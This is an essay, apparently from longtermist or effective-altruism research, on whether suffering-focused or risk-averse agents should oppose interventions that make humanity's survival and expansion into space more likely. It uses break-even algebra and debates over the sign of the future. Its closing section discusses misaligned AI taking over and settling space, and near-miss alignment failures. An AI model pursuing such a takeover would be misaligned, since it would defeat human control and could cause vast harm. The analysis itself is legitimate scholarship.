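# When Improving the Future Also Makes Survival More Likely: Side Effects That Divide Longtermists

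## Shared longtermist priorities and the views that count survival as bad

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent global priorities are to secure a long future for humanity, and perhaps for all sentient life, and to improve the lives in that future. Pettigrew (2024) defines it in roughly this way in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* and gives the usual argument for it, which is that resources spent on these aims have a higher expected value than the same resources spent on people alive now. The future could last millions of years and hold many times more beings than exist today, so even a small change in its course would affect a great many lives. Much of the discussion takes place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

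Many longtermists concentrate on extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out, whether or not AI systems or another species continue afterwards. Others concentrate on s-risks, which are risks of suffering far greater than all suffering on Earth so far. For both groups, the stakes lie mostly in space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity comes from scenarios of expansion, in which present human civilisation or AI systems descended from it settle space on a large scale. Those scenarios contain most of the beings who might ever live.

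People with a suffering-focused view give special priority to preventing suffering, but they need not think extinction would be good. The researcher Lukas Gloor draws a related distinction based on what a moral view implies in practice, once its holder has considered the facts. The best use of effort is to make bad outcomes less likely on a downside-focused view, and to help bring about a very large and good future on an upside-focused one.

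To illustrate Gloor's reasoning, suppose that in 10% of possible futures life goes on much as it does now, with all suffering confined to Earth, and that in another 10% a civilisation settles space and fills it with misery. Making the miserable settlement just one percentage point less likely would prevent far more suffering than turning every one of the Earthbound futures into a paradise, because settled space could hold so many more beings than one planet. Scale also explains why people disagree about a flawed paradise, in which 99% of an astronomically large population live very well and 1% suffer greatly. People with upside-focused views would rank this future close to the best available, while those with strongly downside-focused views would consider it an s-risk that had come true.

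Whether a person is upside-focused or downside-focused depends on what they expect of the future as well as on their values. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, and they are usually upside-focused because they expect more room for creating happiness than for preventing suffering. If they had good reason to expect a terrible future, the same moral theory would make them downside-focused.

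### Common ground and its condition

The two groups still often name the same priorities. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) lists four areas where almost all longtermists can agree.

- **Better values.** Future actors will shape the world according to what they care about, so it helps if they are impartial, if they count the well-being of all sentient beings (animals included, and possibly digital minds), and if they give weight to those who live later. Influencing people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings goes by the name of moral circle expansion.
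- **Compromise over conflict.** Great-power wars and similar conflicts are dangerous on any plausible longtermist view. Compromise can also give several parties what they want: cultured meat, for instance, could spare animals without asking anyone to change their diet.
- **Foresight and prudence.** Longtermists want careful moral reflection to guide the future, where economic and Darwinian competition might otherwise do so. That means examining powerful technologies before rushing to build them. Baumann's main example is work on the safety and governance of transformative AI.
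- **Political systems.** A stable global dictatorship may become possible in a way it never was before, and malevolent leaders would make one worse.

Baumann limits this agreement to improving the long-term future "assuming civilisation does not go extinct". With this condition, people who disagree about the value of survival can still agree on which futures are better if civilisation survives.

We can hold survival fixed in a thought experiment, but a real project changes several things at once. Baumann's case against conflict is an example. Severe conflict is a risk factor for s-risks, and it also raises the chance of extinction or collapse. Preventing a great-power war therefore probably improves the future that follows and also makes survival more likely. The first change is a quality effect, which is a change in how good or bad the future is, given that expansion happens. The second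 is a survival side effect, which is a change in the probability of survival and expansion caused by an intervention with some other aim. A survival side effect can also lower that probability. Baumann also mentions caution about technologies that enable imprudent space colonisation, and such caution could well make expansion slower or less likely.

### The objection

Someone who dislikes the survival side effect can turn it into an argument against a shared priority. It has four premises.

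1. The intervention improves the future, given that civilisation survives.
2. It also makes survival and expansion more likely.
3. The agent thinks that expansion is bad in expectation.
4. By the agent's lights, the harm from the added chance of expansion outweighs the improvement.

If all four premises hold, the agent should regard the intervention as harmful overall, even though it improves the futures in which civilisation survives. Premise 1 is why the intervention is on the shared list, and the objection fails if any of the other three is false. If the intervention leaves the odds of survival unchanged or lowers them, the agent has no reason to object. An agent who thinks expansion is good will count the added chance of it as a further benefit. An agent who thinks expansion is bad can still favour an intervention that greatly improves the quality of the future and only slightly raises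 the odds of survival.

Whether premises 2 and 4 hold depends on the intervention. Premise 3 depends on the agent, and only agents for whom it holds have any reason to worry. Because the premise is stated "in expectation", the agent has to average over the good and bad ways expansion could go, weighted by probability, and compare the result with what would happen otherwise (which may include some other species or civilisation settling the same space). Almost everyone agrees that some futures are worse than extinction, but far fewer people think the average future is.

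### Who thinks expansion is bad

Strict negative utilitarians reach premise 3 most directly. In the absolute version of their view, only suffering counts. In the lexical version, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering. A threshold version applies this rule only to suffering beyond a certain severity. Expansion will almost certainly contain some extreme suffering, and on these views no number of happy lives can make up for it. Whether expansion is good or bad then depends entirely on whether it prevents more suffering than it causes.

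On weaker views, happiness can compensate for suffering. Let *H* be the happiness one expects from expansion, *S* the suffering one expects, and *w* the units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Expansion is bad in expectation when *wS* is greater than *H*. Someone who expects fifty units of happiness for each unit of suffering will therefore welcome expansion if *w* is 10 and reject it if *w* is 100.

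Gloor has put a very rough cut-off at about 100, and has named 1,000 as a more cautious figure. He is comparing extreme suffering with extreme happiness, and warns that neither has proper units. His cut-off marks the point where a person's priorities become downside-focused, whereas premise 3 depends on whether expansion is good or bad on balance. A person could spend a whole career on s-risks because that is where effort does most good, and still expect expansion to be mildly positive, so the objection does not affect all downside-focused people.

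The objection also applies to people who give suffering no extra weight. With *w* equal to 1, expansion is still bad if *S* exceeds *H*. A symmetric utilitarian might expect *S* to exceed *H* after considering factory farming, the lives of most wild animals, or how readily a future society might create digital minds as tools without asking whether they suffer.

Pettigrew's argument adds a fourth group, people who are averse to risk. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) observes that any effort to secure a long happy future may make the future long without making it happy. Such an effort therefore also raises the chance of a long miserable future, even if by a smaller amount. Someone who maximises expected utility can accept this because the gain outweighs the loss, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst cases may be unable to.

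The argument uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory, in which a choice depends on probabilities, utilities and a risk function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0, a long happy future +100 and a long miserable one −100, and that survival leads to the happy future with probability *q*. The expected utility of survival is 100(2*q* − 1), which is positive whenever *q* is above 0.5. Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome, −100, and adds the possible improvement of 200 multiplied by the risk function of *q*. If that function is *q*², survival is worth 200*q*² − 100, which is positive only when *q* is above about 0.71. At *q* = 0.6, survival is worth +20 under expected utility and −28 under the risk-averse rule, even though both calculations give happiness and suffering the same weight.

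Pettigrew argues that consequentialists are morally required to use a risk-averse rule here, and that such a rule sometimes recommends hastening extinction. He stays agnostic on whether to accept that result or treat it as refuting the consequentialism, or the theory of value, that led to it. The case for requiring everyone to be risk-averse rests partly on Buchak's view about choices made on behalf of others. Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks such choices should be highly risk-averse by default, especially when they mainly affect future people.

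Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, dispute this at several points. They doubt that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist, and therefore which attitudes to risk they will have, so there is no fixed set of future attitudes to defer to. Finally, they deny that significant risk aversion would justify hastening extinction, since reducing the dangers humanity will face may be a better response. The last reply does not refute premise 3 for an agent who really is this risk-averse. The first two do more to limit the argument's force, because they imply that others have no duty to share such an agent's attitude.

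### The dispute over the sign

The number of longtermists who should accept premise 3 depends heavily on what expansion would be like. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are moderately optimistic about it, and suffering-focused critics have replied to them in some detail.

Extrapolating from the present does little to settle whether the future would be good or bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a simple model of a civilisation like ours spreading humans, farmed animals and wild animals through space. The result was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated the sum, but negative when they used the square root of that number. With the square root, an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth, so suffering wild animals dominate. They add that changing other low-confidence assumptions could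 flip the sign again.

Their main argument is more abstract and starts from what we would want for others after long, well-informed reflection. Future agents might want the same things, things we would be indifferent to, or the exact opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the exact opposite is unlikely, since there are vastly more ways for preferences to differ from ours than to be their exact opposite. So they expect powerful agents to devote far more resources to creating what we would value than to creating what we would abhor. If future agents wanted things we are indifferent to, most resources would go to those things. The good futures would then contain more net value than the bad ones contain net disvalue, even if the good ones were a minority.

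The critics accept much of this but deny that it yields a good future. A great deal of suffering can occur without anyone wanting it. People who built factory farms wanted cheap meat, and agents who create sentient tools might want only efficient tools. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge such side effects, but reply that a little concern for these beings could prevent much of their suffering, because most of it could probably be avoided while keeping most of the productivity. This reply is fairly strong for a symmetric utilitarian. It is much weaker for someone with a high *w*, who would have to accept the remaining suffering in return for happiness that counts for little.

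Another argument could move people who give suffering no extra weight. Many longtermists think that value is complex, so a world must get many things right at once to be very good. Intense pain can be very bad without any such combination. If so, futures that get some of these things wrong could contain plenty of simple harms like pain and little of the complex good, and the case for optimism has to rest on a few excellent outcomes. How far this lowers the average value of possible futures depends on how likely those outcomes are and how good they would be, which nobody knows. The argument gives symmetric utilitarians a possible route to pessimism but doesn't show that pessimism is correct.

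A further disagreement depends almost entirely on a guess about how much more future agents would spend on altruistic aims than on their opposites. These agents might discover that the universe already contains beings we would care about, and relieve their suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the chance of such a discovery at 20%, and suppose that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go to relief. They also assume that agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on their opposites. From a disvalue-focused perspective, about 5% of the relevant resources would then reduce existing disvalue and 2.5% would create more of it, so humanity would prevent twice as much as it caused. The critics think 10 to 1 is the highest defensible ratio, partly because people may try to help by spreading more life, and more suffering with it. The same formula then gives 4.5% for relief and 10%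 for new disvalue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe their inputs as wild guesses, and since changing this one reverses the result, neither ratio can support much of a conclusion.

On one popular argument the two sides largely agree. It holds that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to expand, and can decline if expansion would be bad. But descendants wise enough to decline would probably have expanded fairly humanely anyway, while indifferent or malicious ones would not decline. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values:

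| Moral view that proves right | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decline to expand |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

The option to decline removes a loss of 10 but not the loss of 100. With equal weight on all four cases, the average rises only from −3.75 to −1.25.

The dispute is moral as well as factual. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mostly reason from a total view, on which one sums welfare across all beings, and adding a being with positive welfare makes the world better. The critics object that a symmetric total view leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which many people find hard to accept. According to this conclusion, for any world full of wonderful lives with no suffering, there is a better world in which an even larger population lives in agony, provided that the second world also contains enough lives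 barely worth living.

But giving suffering more weight does not by itself avoid the conclusion. If suffering counts *w* times as much, *w* times as many barely good lives are enough to reach it again. Avoiding it requires a view on which some suffering cannot be outweighed at all, but a person who holds such a view may have to prefer a mediocre world to a near-utopia with a minuscule chance of a single extremely bad experience. The critics have good grounds for saying that suffering-focused views deserve serious credence, but their argument does not come close to showing that everyone should adopt a strong one.

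The two sides disagree less about who is affected than their conclusions suggest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hold that expansion is negative only on "relatively strongly disvalue-focused views", and positive on a majority, though not an overwhelming one, of views concerned with welfare. They also favour reducing extinction risk because of benefits other than expansion, such as fewer lesser catastrophes and better global coordination. Even for the most sceptical agent they can construct, who has a strong, settled and unusual focus on disvalue, they judge targeted work against extinction to be roughly neutral and very uncertain. An agent who accepts that expansion is bad can therefore still be unsure whether a given effort to prevent extinction is bad.

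### Suffering-focused people who value survival

A suffering-focused view does not commit anyone to premise 3. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the philosopher David Pearce, who calls it naive to suppose that a negative utilitarian would welcome human extinction. He argues that only humans or their successors could ever phase out the cruelties of the rest of the living world. Gloor, by contrast, finds efforts against extinction risks other than AI unpromising for downside-focused agents, and in some cases possibly harmful. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, has become less hopeful about such efforts and no longer supports them. These people have broadly similar priorities and disagree largely because they differ on what civilisation would do with its power.

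Other suffering-focused people value survival for its own sake. Baumann notes that someone can prioritise reducing suffering and still care about humanity's survival, for instance by recognising several basic values or by rejecting consequentialism. Gloor has described one version that divides morality into care for others, which may be wholly downside-focused, and respect for people's own goals and projects. That respect favours survival because most people want humanity to continue. Another version judges the history of the world as a whole, and holds that continuity, discovery and a favourable balance of good over bad lives add value beyond the sum of individual welfare. Many suffering-focused people also care directly about the billions of deaths that extinction would involve, whatever they think of the distant future.

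A pluralist of this kind would accept premise 3 only if they thought the expected suffering outweighed everything else they value in survival, and that requires much more than a suffering-focused ethic. Moral uncertainty also gives people with a strong suffering-focused view a reason to doubt premise 3, since even modest credence in the value of happy lives makes expansion look less bad. But it makes expansion look worse to symmetric utilitarians who take suffering-focused views seriously. People who accept premise 3 still have strong reasons not to raise extinction risk, including cooperation with others.

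## When a survival side effect outweighs an improvement in quality

According to the objection's fourth premise, the harm from added expansion outweighs the improvement in quality. We can use algebra to find when this is true. Let *S* now stand for the probability of expansion and *H* for the net harm an agent expects if expansion happens. (Earlier these letters stood for suffering and happiness.) Anyone who accepts premise 3 takes *H* to be positive. Suppose for now that the harm in a future without expansion is negligible by comparison. The expected harm of the future is then *S* × *H*.

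*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses a more hopeful version of this product, in which the value of the future is roughly Surviving times Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The paper assumes that Flourishing is positive. An agent who thinks expansion is bad can use the same product with a negative value for Flourishing, though the probability of survival differs somewhat from the probability of expansion. A civilisation could survive the century and never leave Earth, and a takeover by AI systems could count as a failure to survive in the paper's sense and still lead to expansion.

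### The break-even condition

Suppose an intervention raises the probability of expansion by *d* and cuts the harm of expansion by a proportion *r*. Expected harm goes from *SH* to (*S* + *d*)(1 − *r*)*H*. The intervention helps if the second quantity is smaller:

- (*S* + *d*)(1 − *r*)*H* < *SH*
- Dividing both sides by *H* gives (*S* + *d*)(1 − *r*) < *S*.
- Rearranging gives *r* > *d* / (*S* + *d*).

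In the last line, equality marks the break-even point. If *S* is 0.80 and *d* is 0.01, *r* has to exceed 0.01/0.81, or about 1.23%. Of 100 equally likely futures, 80 would lead to expansion without the intervention and 81 with it. For the total harm to fall, each of those 81 has to be milder by more than one part in 81.

*H* has dropped out, so the verdict depends on the proportional changes in the amount of expansion and in its quality. Two agents who agree on *S*, *d* and *r* will therefore reach the same verdict even if one thinks expansion would be mildly bad and the other thinks it would be horrific. They will still disagree about how much is at stake, since the gain or loss is a multiple of *H*. But showing that the future would be even worse than people suppose is not, by itself, evidence that an intervention is harmful.

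An essay on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, applies a similar rule to choosing which of two factors to change when you want to increase their product and can change only one. The larger percentage increase is better, so raising one factor by 2% beats raising the other by 1%, whatever their starting sizes. In our case, however, a single intervention changes both factors, and the agent dislikes one of the changes.

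The starting probability matters a good deal, because a rise of one percentage point in the probability of expansion is a small proportional change when expansion is already likely and a large one when it isn't. The essay on Reducing Suffering gives a guess that the probability of humans colonising space is above 10%, and maybe above 40%. Someone who starts from figures like these needs a bigger improvement in quality to outweigh the same rise than someone who starts from 80%.

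| Probability of expansion | Cut in harm that offsets a one-point rise | Cut that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.04% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.23% | 20% |
| 40% | 2.44% | 60% |
| 10% | 9.09% | 90% |

The last column gives the highest possible threshold. The probability of expansion cannot exceed 1, so *d* is at most 1 − *S*, and putting that value into the condition gives a threshold of 1 − *S*. Any *r* above 1 − *S* is therefore enough, however strongly the intervention promotes survival. For an agent who thinks expansion is 99% likely, a 1% cut in harm offsets even a side effect that makes expansion certain. This limit is little help to someone who thinks expansion is 10% likely, because hardly any project could cut the harm by 90%.

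The condition also covers interventions that make expansion less likely. If *d* is −0.01 and *S* is 0.80, the threshold is about −1.27%, so an agent who thinks expansion is bad would benefit even if quality stayed the same. All of this assumes the agent minimises expected harm. A risk-averse agent of the kind Pettigrew describes would also care whether harm is reduced in the worst futures or the milder ones, which *r* does not measure.

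### If extinction leaves harm behind

A future without expansion may contain serious harm too, for instance if another species or an alien civilisation settles the same space. Call the expected harm in that case *E*. Before the intervention, total expected harm is *SH* + (1 − *S*)*E*. Afterwards it is (*S* + *d*)(1 − *r*)*H* + (1 − *S* − *d*)*E*. The second total is smaller when

*r*(*S* + *d*)*H* > *d*(*H* − *E*).

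The left side is the harm that better quality removes, and the right side is the extra harm from replacing some futures without expansion with futures that include it. Only the difference in harm between the two kinds of future counts against survival, so the more harm would remain after extinction, the easier the test is to pass. In the running example, the threshold falls from 1.23% to about 0.62% if *E* is half of *H*.

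If *E* equals *H*, the survival side effect is neutral and any improvement in quality is enough. If *E* is larger than *H*, survival itself reduces expected harm. Baumann mentions a case where an alien civilisation with worse values than ours would colonise space if we did not survive. An agent who expects that has no reason to accept premise 3.

*H* no longer cancels completely once *E* enters the calculation. Doubling *H* alone makes the test harder to pass, while doubling both leaves it unchanged. How bad expansion would be therefore matters, but only relative to what would happen without it.

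### Which worlds the intervention saves

We have so far assumed that the newly saved futures are as bad as the average future with expansion, but there is reason to doubt this. Trammell (2018) argues in *Which World Gets Saved* that the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on what the future is like in the worlds where that catastrophe would have happened. Those worlds may be quite different from the average world.

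His example contrasts two hypotheses about human psychology. The first is that violence keeps declining until people live in lasting peace. The second is that some impulse to violence always remains and repeatedly leads to torture and world wars. An asteroid is equally likely to strike either kind of world, so deflecting asteroids saves worlds that are about average. Deliberate nuclear war is more likely in the violent kind, so preventing it saves a disproportionate number of violent worlds. If those worlds would go on to have terrible futures, the risk of nuclear war prevents some of those futures by ending civilization first.

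Let *Hm* be the expected harm in the newly saved worlds, after any improvement the intervention has made to them. The futures that would have had expansion anyway now contain *S*(1 − *r*)*H*, and the new ones add *d* × *Hm*. The intervention reduces expected harm when

*r* × *S* × *H* > *d* × *Hm*.

If the saved worlds are three times as bad as the average, then in the running example *r* must exceed 3 × 0.01/0.80, or 3.75%, which is about three times the original threshold. If extinction also leaves harm behind, the right side becomes *d*(*Hm* − *E*).

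Forethought gives a numerical illustration of how far saved worlds could differ from the rest. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in a well-run world and 38% in a badly run one, and Flourishing is 19% and 1% respectively. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we hadn't prevented it. The probability that we live in the badly run world rises from 50% to 95%, because 0.19 of the total risk of 0.20 comes from there. Expected Flourishing falls from 10% to 1.9%, which makes raising Surviving about five times less valuable than it first appeared. (Strictly, the starting figure should be about 12%, because Flourishing is conditional on survival and well-run worlds survive more often.)

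We can reuse these risks for an agent who thinks expansion is bad. Suppose that every world that avoids catastrophe expands, and that only badly run worlds produce harm. Badly run worlds make up about 39% of the worlds that survive unaided but 95% of those an intervention saves, so the saved worlds are on average about two and a half times as bad as those that survive unaided. The threshold for a one-point rise is then roughly 3%. With these risks, the factor would reach three only if well-run futures had positive value. A factor of three is therefore a fairly strong assumption, even in an example designed to make the two groups differ.

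Commenters on Trammell's essay pointed out several limits to the argument. One noted that much of the danger of nuclear war comes from accidents, which are weaker evidence of whether a society is violent. Trammell accepted that efforts against nuclear war and against asteroids might therefore not differ so much. Another commenter argued that human behaviour is malleable, so a war that nearly happened this century is weak evidence about how people will behave centuries from now. Gloor wrote that he often reasons this way about longtermist priorities but isn't sure it has ever led him to a useful conclusion. Forethought also describes a case where the opposite may hold. If very efficient algorithms are possible, dangerous AI may arrive sooner, but the same computing power could also produce more value. The worlds most in need of saving from AI would then have more potential value. Forethought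 thinks the pessimistic argument is stronger but says the matter is debatable.

The danger that makes a saved world worse can also make it less likely to expand. According to the notes to the same paper, which the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) reposted in full, the catastrophes we prevent mostly occur in worlds where the yearly risk is high, and because risks persist over time, such worlds are more likely to succumb to a later catastrophe. If an intervention saves one world in a hundred this century and half of those are lost before they expand, *d* is only half a percentage point. Even if saved worlds are three times as bad as the average, the threshold would then be about 1.9% instead of 3.75%.

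Some interventions tend to save better worlds. Trammell's example is moral circle expansion, which lowers extinction risk only if it makes people more compassionate, so the worlds it saves are disproportionately good ones. If the saved worlds are half as bad as the average, the threshold in the running example is about 0.63%. An agent therefore needs to know both how an intervention promotes survival and by how much.

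### Agents who also value happiness

For a strict negative utilitarian, cutting suffering by 1% cuts *H* by 1%. The effect is larger for someone who thinks happiness can partly make up for suffering. For example, an agent might need ten units of happiness to compensate for one unit of suffering, and expect expansion to bring eight units of happiness for every unit of suffering. For this agent, the suffering counts for 10 and the happiness for 8, so the net harm is 2. A 1% cut in suffering lowers the 10 to 9.9, which reduces the net harm from 2 to 1.9, or by 5%.

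For this agent, a cut in suffering of only about 0.25% is enough to offset a one-point rise in the probability of expansion, whereas the strict negative utilitarian needs a cut of 1.23%. Raising happiness by 1% while suffering stays the same also helps, because it reduces net harm by 4%, from 2 to 1.92. The strict negative utilitarian sees no value in that change.

This effect grows stronger as happiness comes closer to balancing suffering, and once happiness outweighs suffering, the agent no longer thinks expansion is bad. People who only just accept premise 3 therefore have the least reason to reject the shared priorities. The objection is strongest for people who give happiness no weight, or so little that it hardly offsets the suffering.

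The same leverage can work against an intervention. Suppose a policy cuts suffering by 1% but also reduces happiness by 2%. Suffering falls to 9.9 and happiness to 7.84, so net harm rises from 2 to 2.06. Leaving survival aside, a strict negative utilitarian would approve of the policy and the milder pessimist would not. When we estimate *r* for a particular agent, we therefore need to count everything that agent cares about.

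### Reversed signs and lowered rankings

A survival side effect can make an intervention less valuable without making it harmful. The table compares four projects that cost the same, and it assumes that the newly saved worlds are as bad as the average. The probability of expansion starts at 0.80, so expected harm without any of the projects is 0.8000*H*.

| Project | Cut in harm | Rise in probability of expansion | Expected harm afterwards |
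|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | None | 0.7840*H* |
| B | 2% | 1 percentage point | 0.7938*H* |
| C | 1% | None | 0.7920*H* |
| D | 1% | 1 percentage point | 0.8019*H* |

The side effect removes about 61% of Project B's benefit, and B now ranks below C. An agent who thinks expansion is bad should spend their own money on C first. But B still leaves the future better than doing nothing would, so the agent should be glad if someone else pays for it. Project D's value has gone from positive to negative, so the agent would prefer that nobody carried it out, even if it were free.

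An intervention's ranking depends on what else the agent could do with the same resources, but its sign, meaning whether it is good or bad overall, does not. Gloor's claim that most work against extinction is unpromising for downside-focused agents is mostly about ranking. His further claim that some of it may be harmful is about sign, and needs more evidence. People can share a priority in the sense that they all want it to succeed, and still disagree about where to send their next donation.

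Tomasik's change of mind about catastrophic risks is a real case in which it was unclear whether reducing a risk would be good or bad on balance. In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on reducing suffering, he suggested in 2013 that even pure negative utilitarians might want to prevent catastrophes such as pandemics. Setting extinction aside, he argued that catastrophes make war more likely, and that war could lead to a reckless race to build advanced AI and a crueller future. By 2015 he had changed his mind, mainly because for some risks, such as malicious biotechnology, the chance of killing everyone is substantial relative to the chance of only causing chaos.

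A 2008 survey cited in the essay illustrates how much this ratio matters. The median respondent gave a 10% probability that the largest engineered pandemic would kill over a billion people, and a 2% probability that it would cause extinction. If survivors would be as likely to expand as a civilization that avoided the pandemic, and extinction leaves no harm behind, then prevention adds a future in 2% of cases and averts a survivable catastrophe in another 8%. A pure negative utilitarian would gain from prevention only if the catastrophe would make the future more than 25% worse. For natural pandemics the medians were 5% and 0.05%, so the threshold is only about 1%. These are old and rough guesses, but they show how the same agent could gain from preventing one disaster and lose from preventing a similar one.

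### The upside-focused agent

Someone who expects the future to be good can use the same product, with value in place of harm. Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, figures that Forethought uses for illustration, and an intervention raises them to 81% and 10.1%. The value of the future rises from 8% of the best feasible outcome to 8.181%. The higher chance of survival adds 0.1 percentage points, and the slightly better future if we survive adds 0.081. Both effects count in favour of the intervention, so there is no break-even point.

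Upside-focused agents may still disagree about which effect deserves more effort. With these figures, adding a percentage point to Flourishing does eight times as much good as adding one to Surviving. According to a passage from MacAskill in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing every risk to survival, since either change would make the future worth 10% of the best feasible one.

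The upside-focused agent faces a trade-off when an intervention improves quality but makes survival less likely. If Surviving falls from 80% to 79%, Flourishing must rise by more than 1.27% of its current value to compensate. The agent may also object to a rise in survival if the worlds saved are bad enough. According to a note in MacAskill's repost, worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a high risk of astronomical suffering, so on some moral views the saved worlds could be bad in expectation even though the average future is good. Preventing that catastrophe would then be harmful in itself, and even an optimist about the future would have to ask whether the improvement in quality was large enough to outweigh the harm.

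## Why preventing extinction is not the same as causing expansion into space

Agents who think expansion is bad object to human survival mainly because survivors might settle space. When they apply the break-even condition, they therefore need the change in the probability of expansion, not the change in extinction risk. An intervention that reduces extinction risk can raise the probability of expansion by a much smaller amount, or even lower it. These agents also need to know who or what would occupy the same space if humans didn't.

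### Catastrophes that only delay expansion

Most disasters that could bring down civilisation would probably leave some people alive, and their descendants might rebuild and expand later. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk collects several views on how likely this is. The economist Robin Hanson expects survivors to regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years, provided they can share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thinks the risk that civilisation would never recover from a nuclear war is fairly low, even if the war killed the overwhelming majority of people. Stuart Armstrong, who works in the same field, points out that many technically skilled people would survive, for example in submarines.

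Tomasik leans the same way but is less sure that industry would re-emerge than that civilisation would. Civilisations arose independently in several parts of the world, whereas no two industrial revolutions have been fully independent. Survivors would also lack the surface minerals and easily drilled oil we have already used up. Hanson replies that growth rates don't seem to depend much on natural resources, though growth may stop if resources fall below some minimum.

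For an agent who wants to prevent suffering in space, delaying expansion achieves very little compared with preventing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that, for a utilitarian who wants to fill space with happy lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying expansion by more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so starting late loses only a small part of the resources a civilisation could use. By the same arithmetic, a delay of 20,000 years would prevent no more harm than lowering the probability of expansion by 0.002 percentage points.

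Gloor estimates a chance of about 80–93% that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would delay expansion into space rather than prevent it. He infers that preventing all such catastrophes would make expansion 10–20% more likely. He tentatively concludes that, for downside-focused agents, this harm outweighs the benefits of a more stable world. He relied largely on people who had studied recovery more closely, and has said that he feels least knowledgeable about this part of his analysis.

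The inference leaves out a step, because the 80–93% applies only once a catastrophe has happened. Gloor's own note on the figure supports this reading. He defends it by arguing that a few people would probably live through even a war that ended civilisation, and that their numbers could then grow again. He gives no probability for the war itself. So the chance that a catastrophe would rule out expansion for good is 7–20%, and we have to multiply this by the chance of a catastrophe to find out what prevention changes. (A reader's comment quotes the original estimate as 80–90%, and subtracting those figures from 100% gives exactly the 10–20% in his inference.)

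If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, preventing it adds roughly 0.7–2 percentage points to the probability of expansion. If the chance is 30%, prevention adds 2.1–6 points. Gloor's figure could be right only if the catastrophe were close to certain. Even these increases would occur only if biological and nuclear risk were completely eliminated and a civilisation spared the catastrophe were certain to expand. A project that removed a hundredth of a 10% risk would add at most about 0.02 points.

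The correction makes the side effect much smaller but does not by itself reverse Gloor's verdict. Prevention may also help because a rebuilt civilisation would have worse values or politics, but this benefit also arises only if a catastrophe would otherwise have happened, so it shrinks by the same factor. With Gloor's range, prevention lowers expected harm if the rebuilt civilisation's expansion would be more than about 8–25% worse than ours, whatever the chance of a catastrophe. The correction matters more for interventions with benefits that don't depend on a catastrophe, such as closer cooperation between states in ordinary times, because it shrinks the unwanted side effect without reducing those benefits.

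### AI systems that outlive humanity

Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could end humanity and still settle space, because extra resources would help it pursue almost any goal. This is why Tomasik, in the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats AI as an exception to his doubts about preventing extinction. The Center's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns more generally that outcomes in which humans go extinct could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

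Suppose a human-led civilisation would expand into space 80% of the time, and an AI that had taken over would do so 90% of the time. Lowering the risk of takeover by ten percentage points would then lower the probability of expansion by one point. If the AI would expand only 70% of the time, the same reduction would raise the probability by one point. By contrast, removing a 10% chance that a pathogen kills everyone would raise it by eight points. Reducing the risk of AI takeover therefore mainly changes who expands, and someone who thinks expansion is bad has to compare the harm from human-led expansion with the harm from AI expansion.

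Gloor thinks this comparison probably favours alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. An AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful. It might build huge numbers of sentient programs to supervise robots or do research, run detailed simulations of evolution, or get into destructive conflicts with rivals. An AI with some concern for suffering could avoid much of this by running fewer or coarser simulations and accepting slightly less efficient designs. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, likewise say that AI far more capable than humans could either produce or prevent such suffering.

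Brauner and Grosse-Holz go further and claim that nearly all moral views would prefer expansion guided by human values to expansion by an AI with arbitrary ones. Their suffering-focused critics think, very tentatively, that a misaligned AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. A difference that small may not determine whether preventing a takeover reduces expected harm. With the 80% and 90% figures above, prevention reduces it as long as human expansion would be less than 12.5% worse than AI expansion. With 80% and 70%, human expansion would have to be at least 12.5% less harmful for prevention to reduce it.

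The near-miss objection concerns alignment that almost succeeds. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik warns that getting alignment mostly right but slightly wrong could cause astronomical suffering. In some of these cases, promoting your values more effectively makes the future worse by those same values. Gloor gives several examples:

- Developers might try to make an AI create as many happy minds as possible but misdescribe happiness, so that it creates vast numbers of minds in conditions that make some of them suffer.
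- They might fix a definition of suffering too early and leave out minds they would have cared about after more thought, such as simple digital minds resembling insects.
- A rival AI might threaten to do things that humans find terrible, in order to make an AI that shares human values give up its resources.

Humans value minds and experiences for their own sake, whereas an AI with an arbitrary goal would value minds only as tools. An AI with roughly human goals is therefore likely to create more minds and experiences, and its mistakes about them could do more damage.

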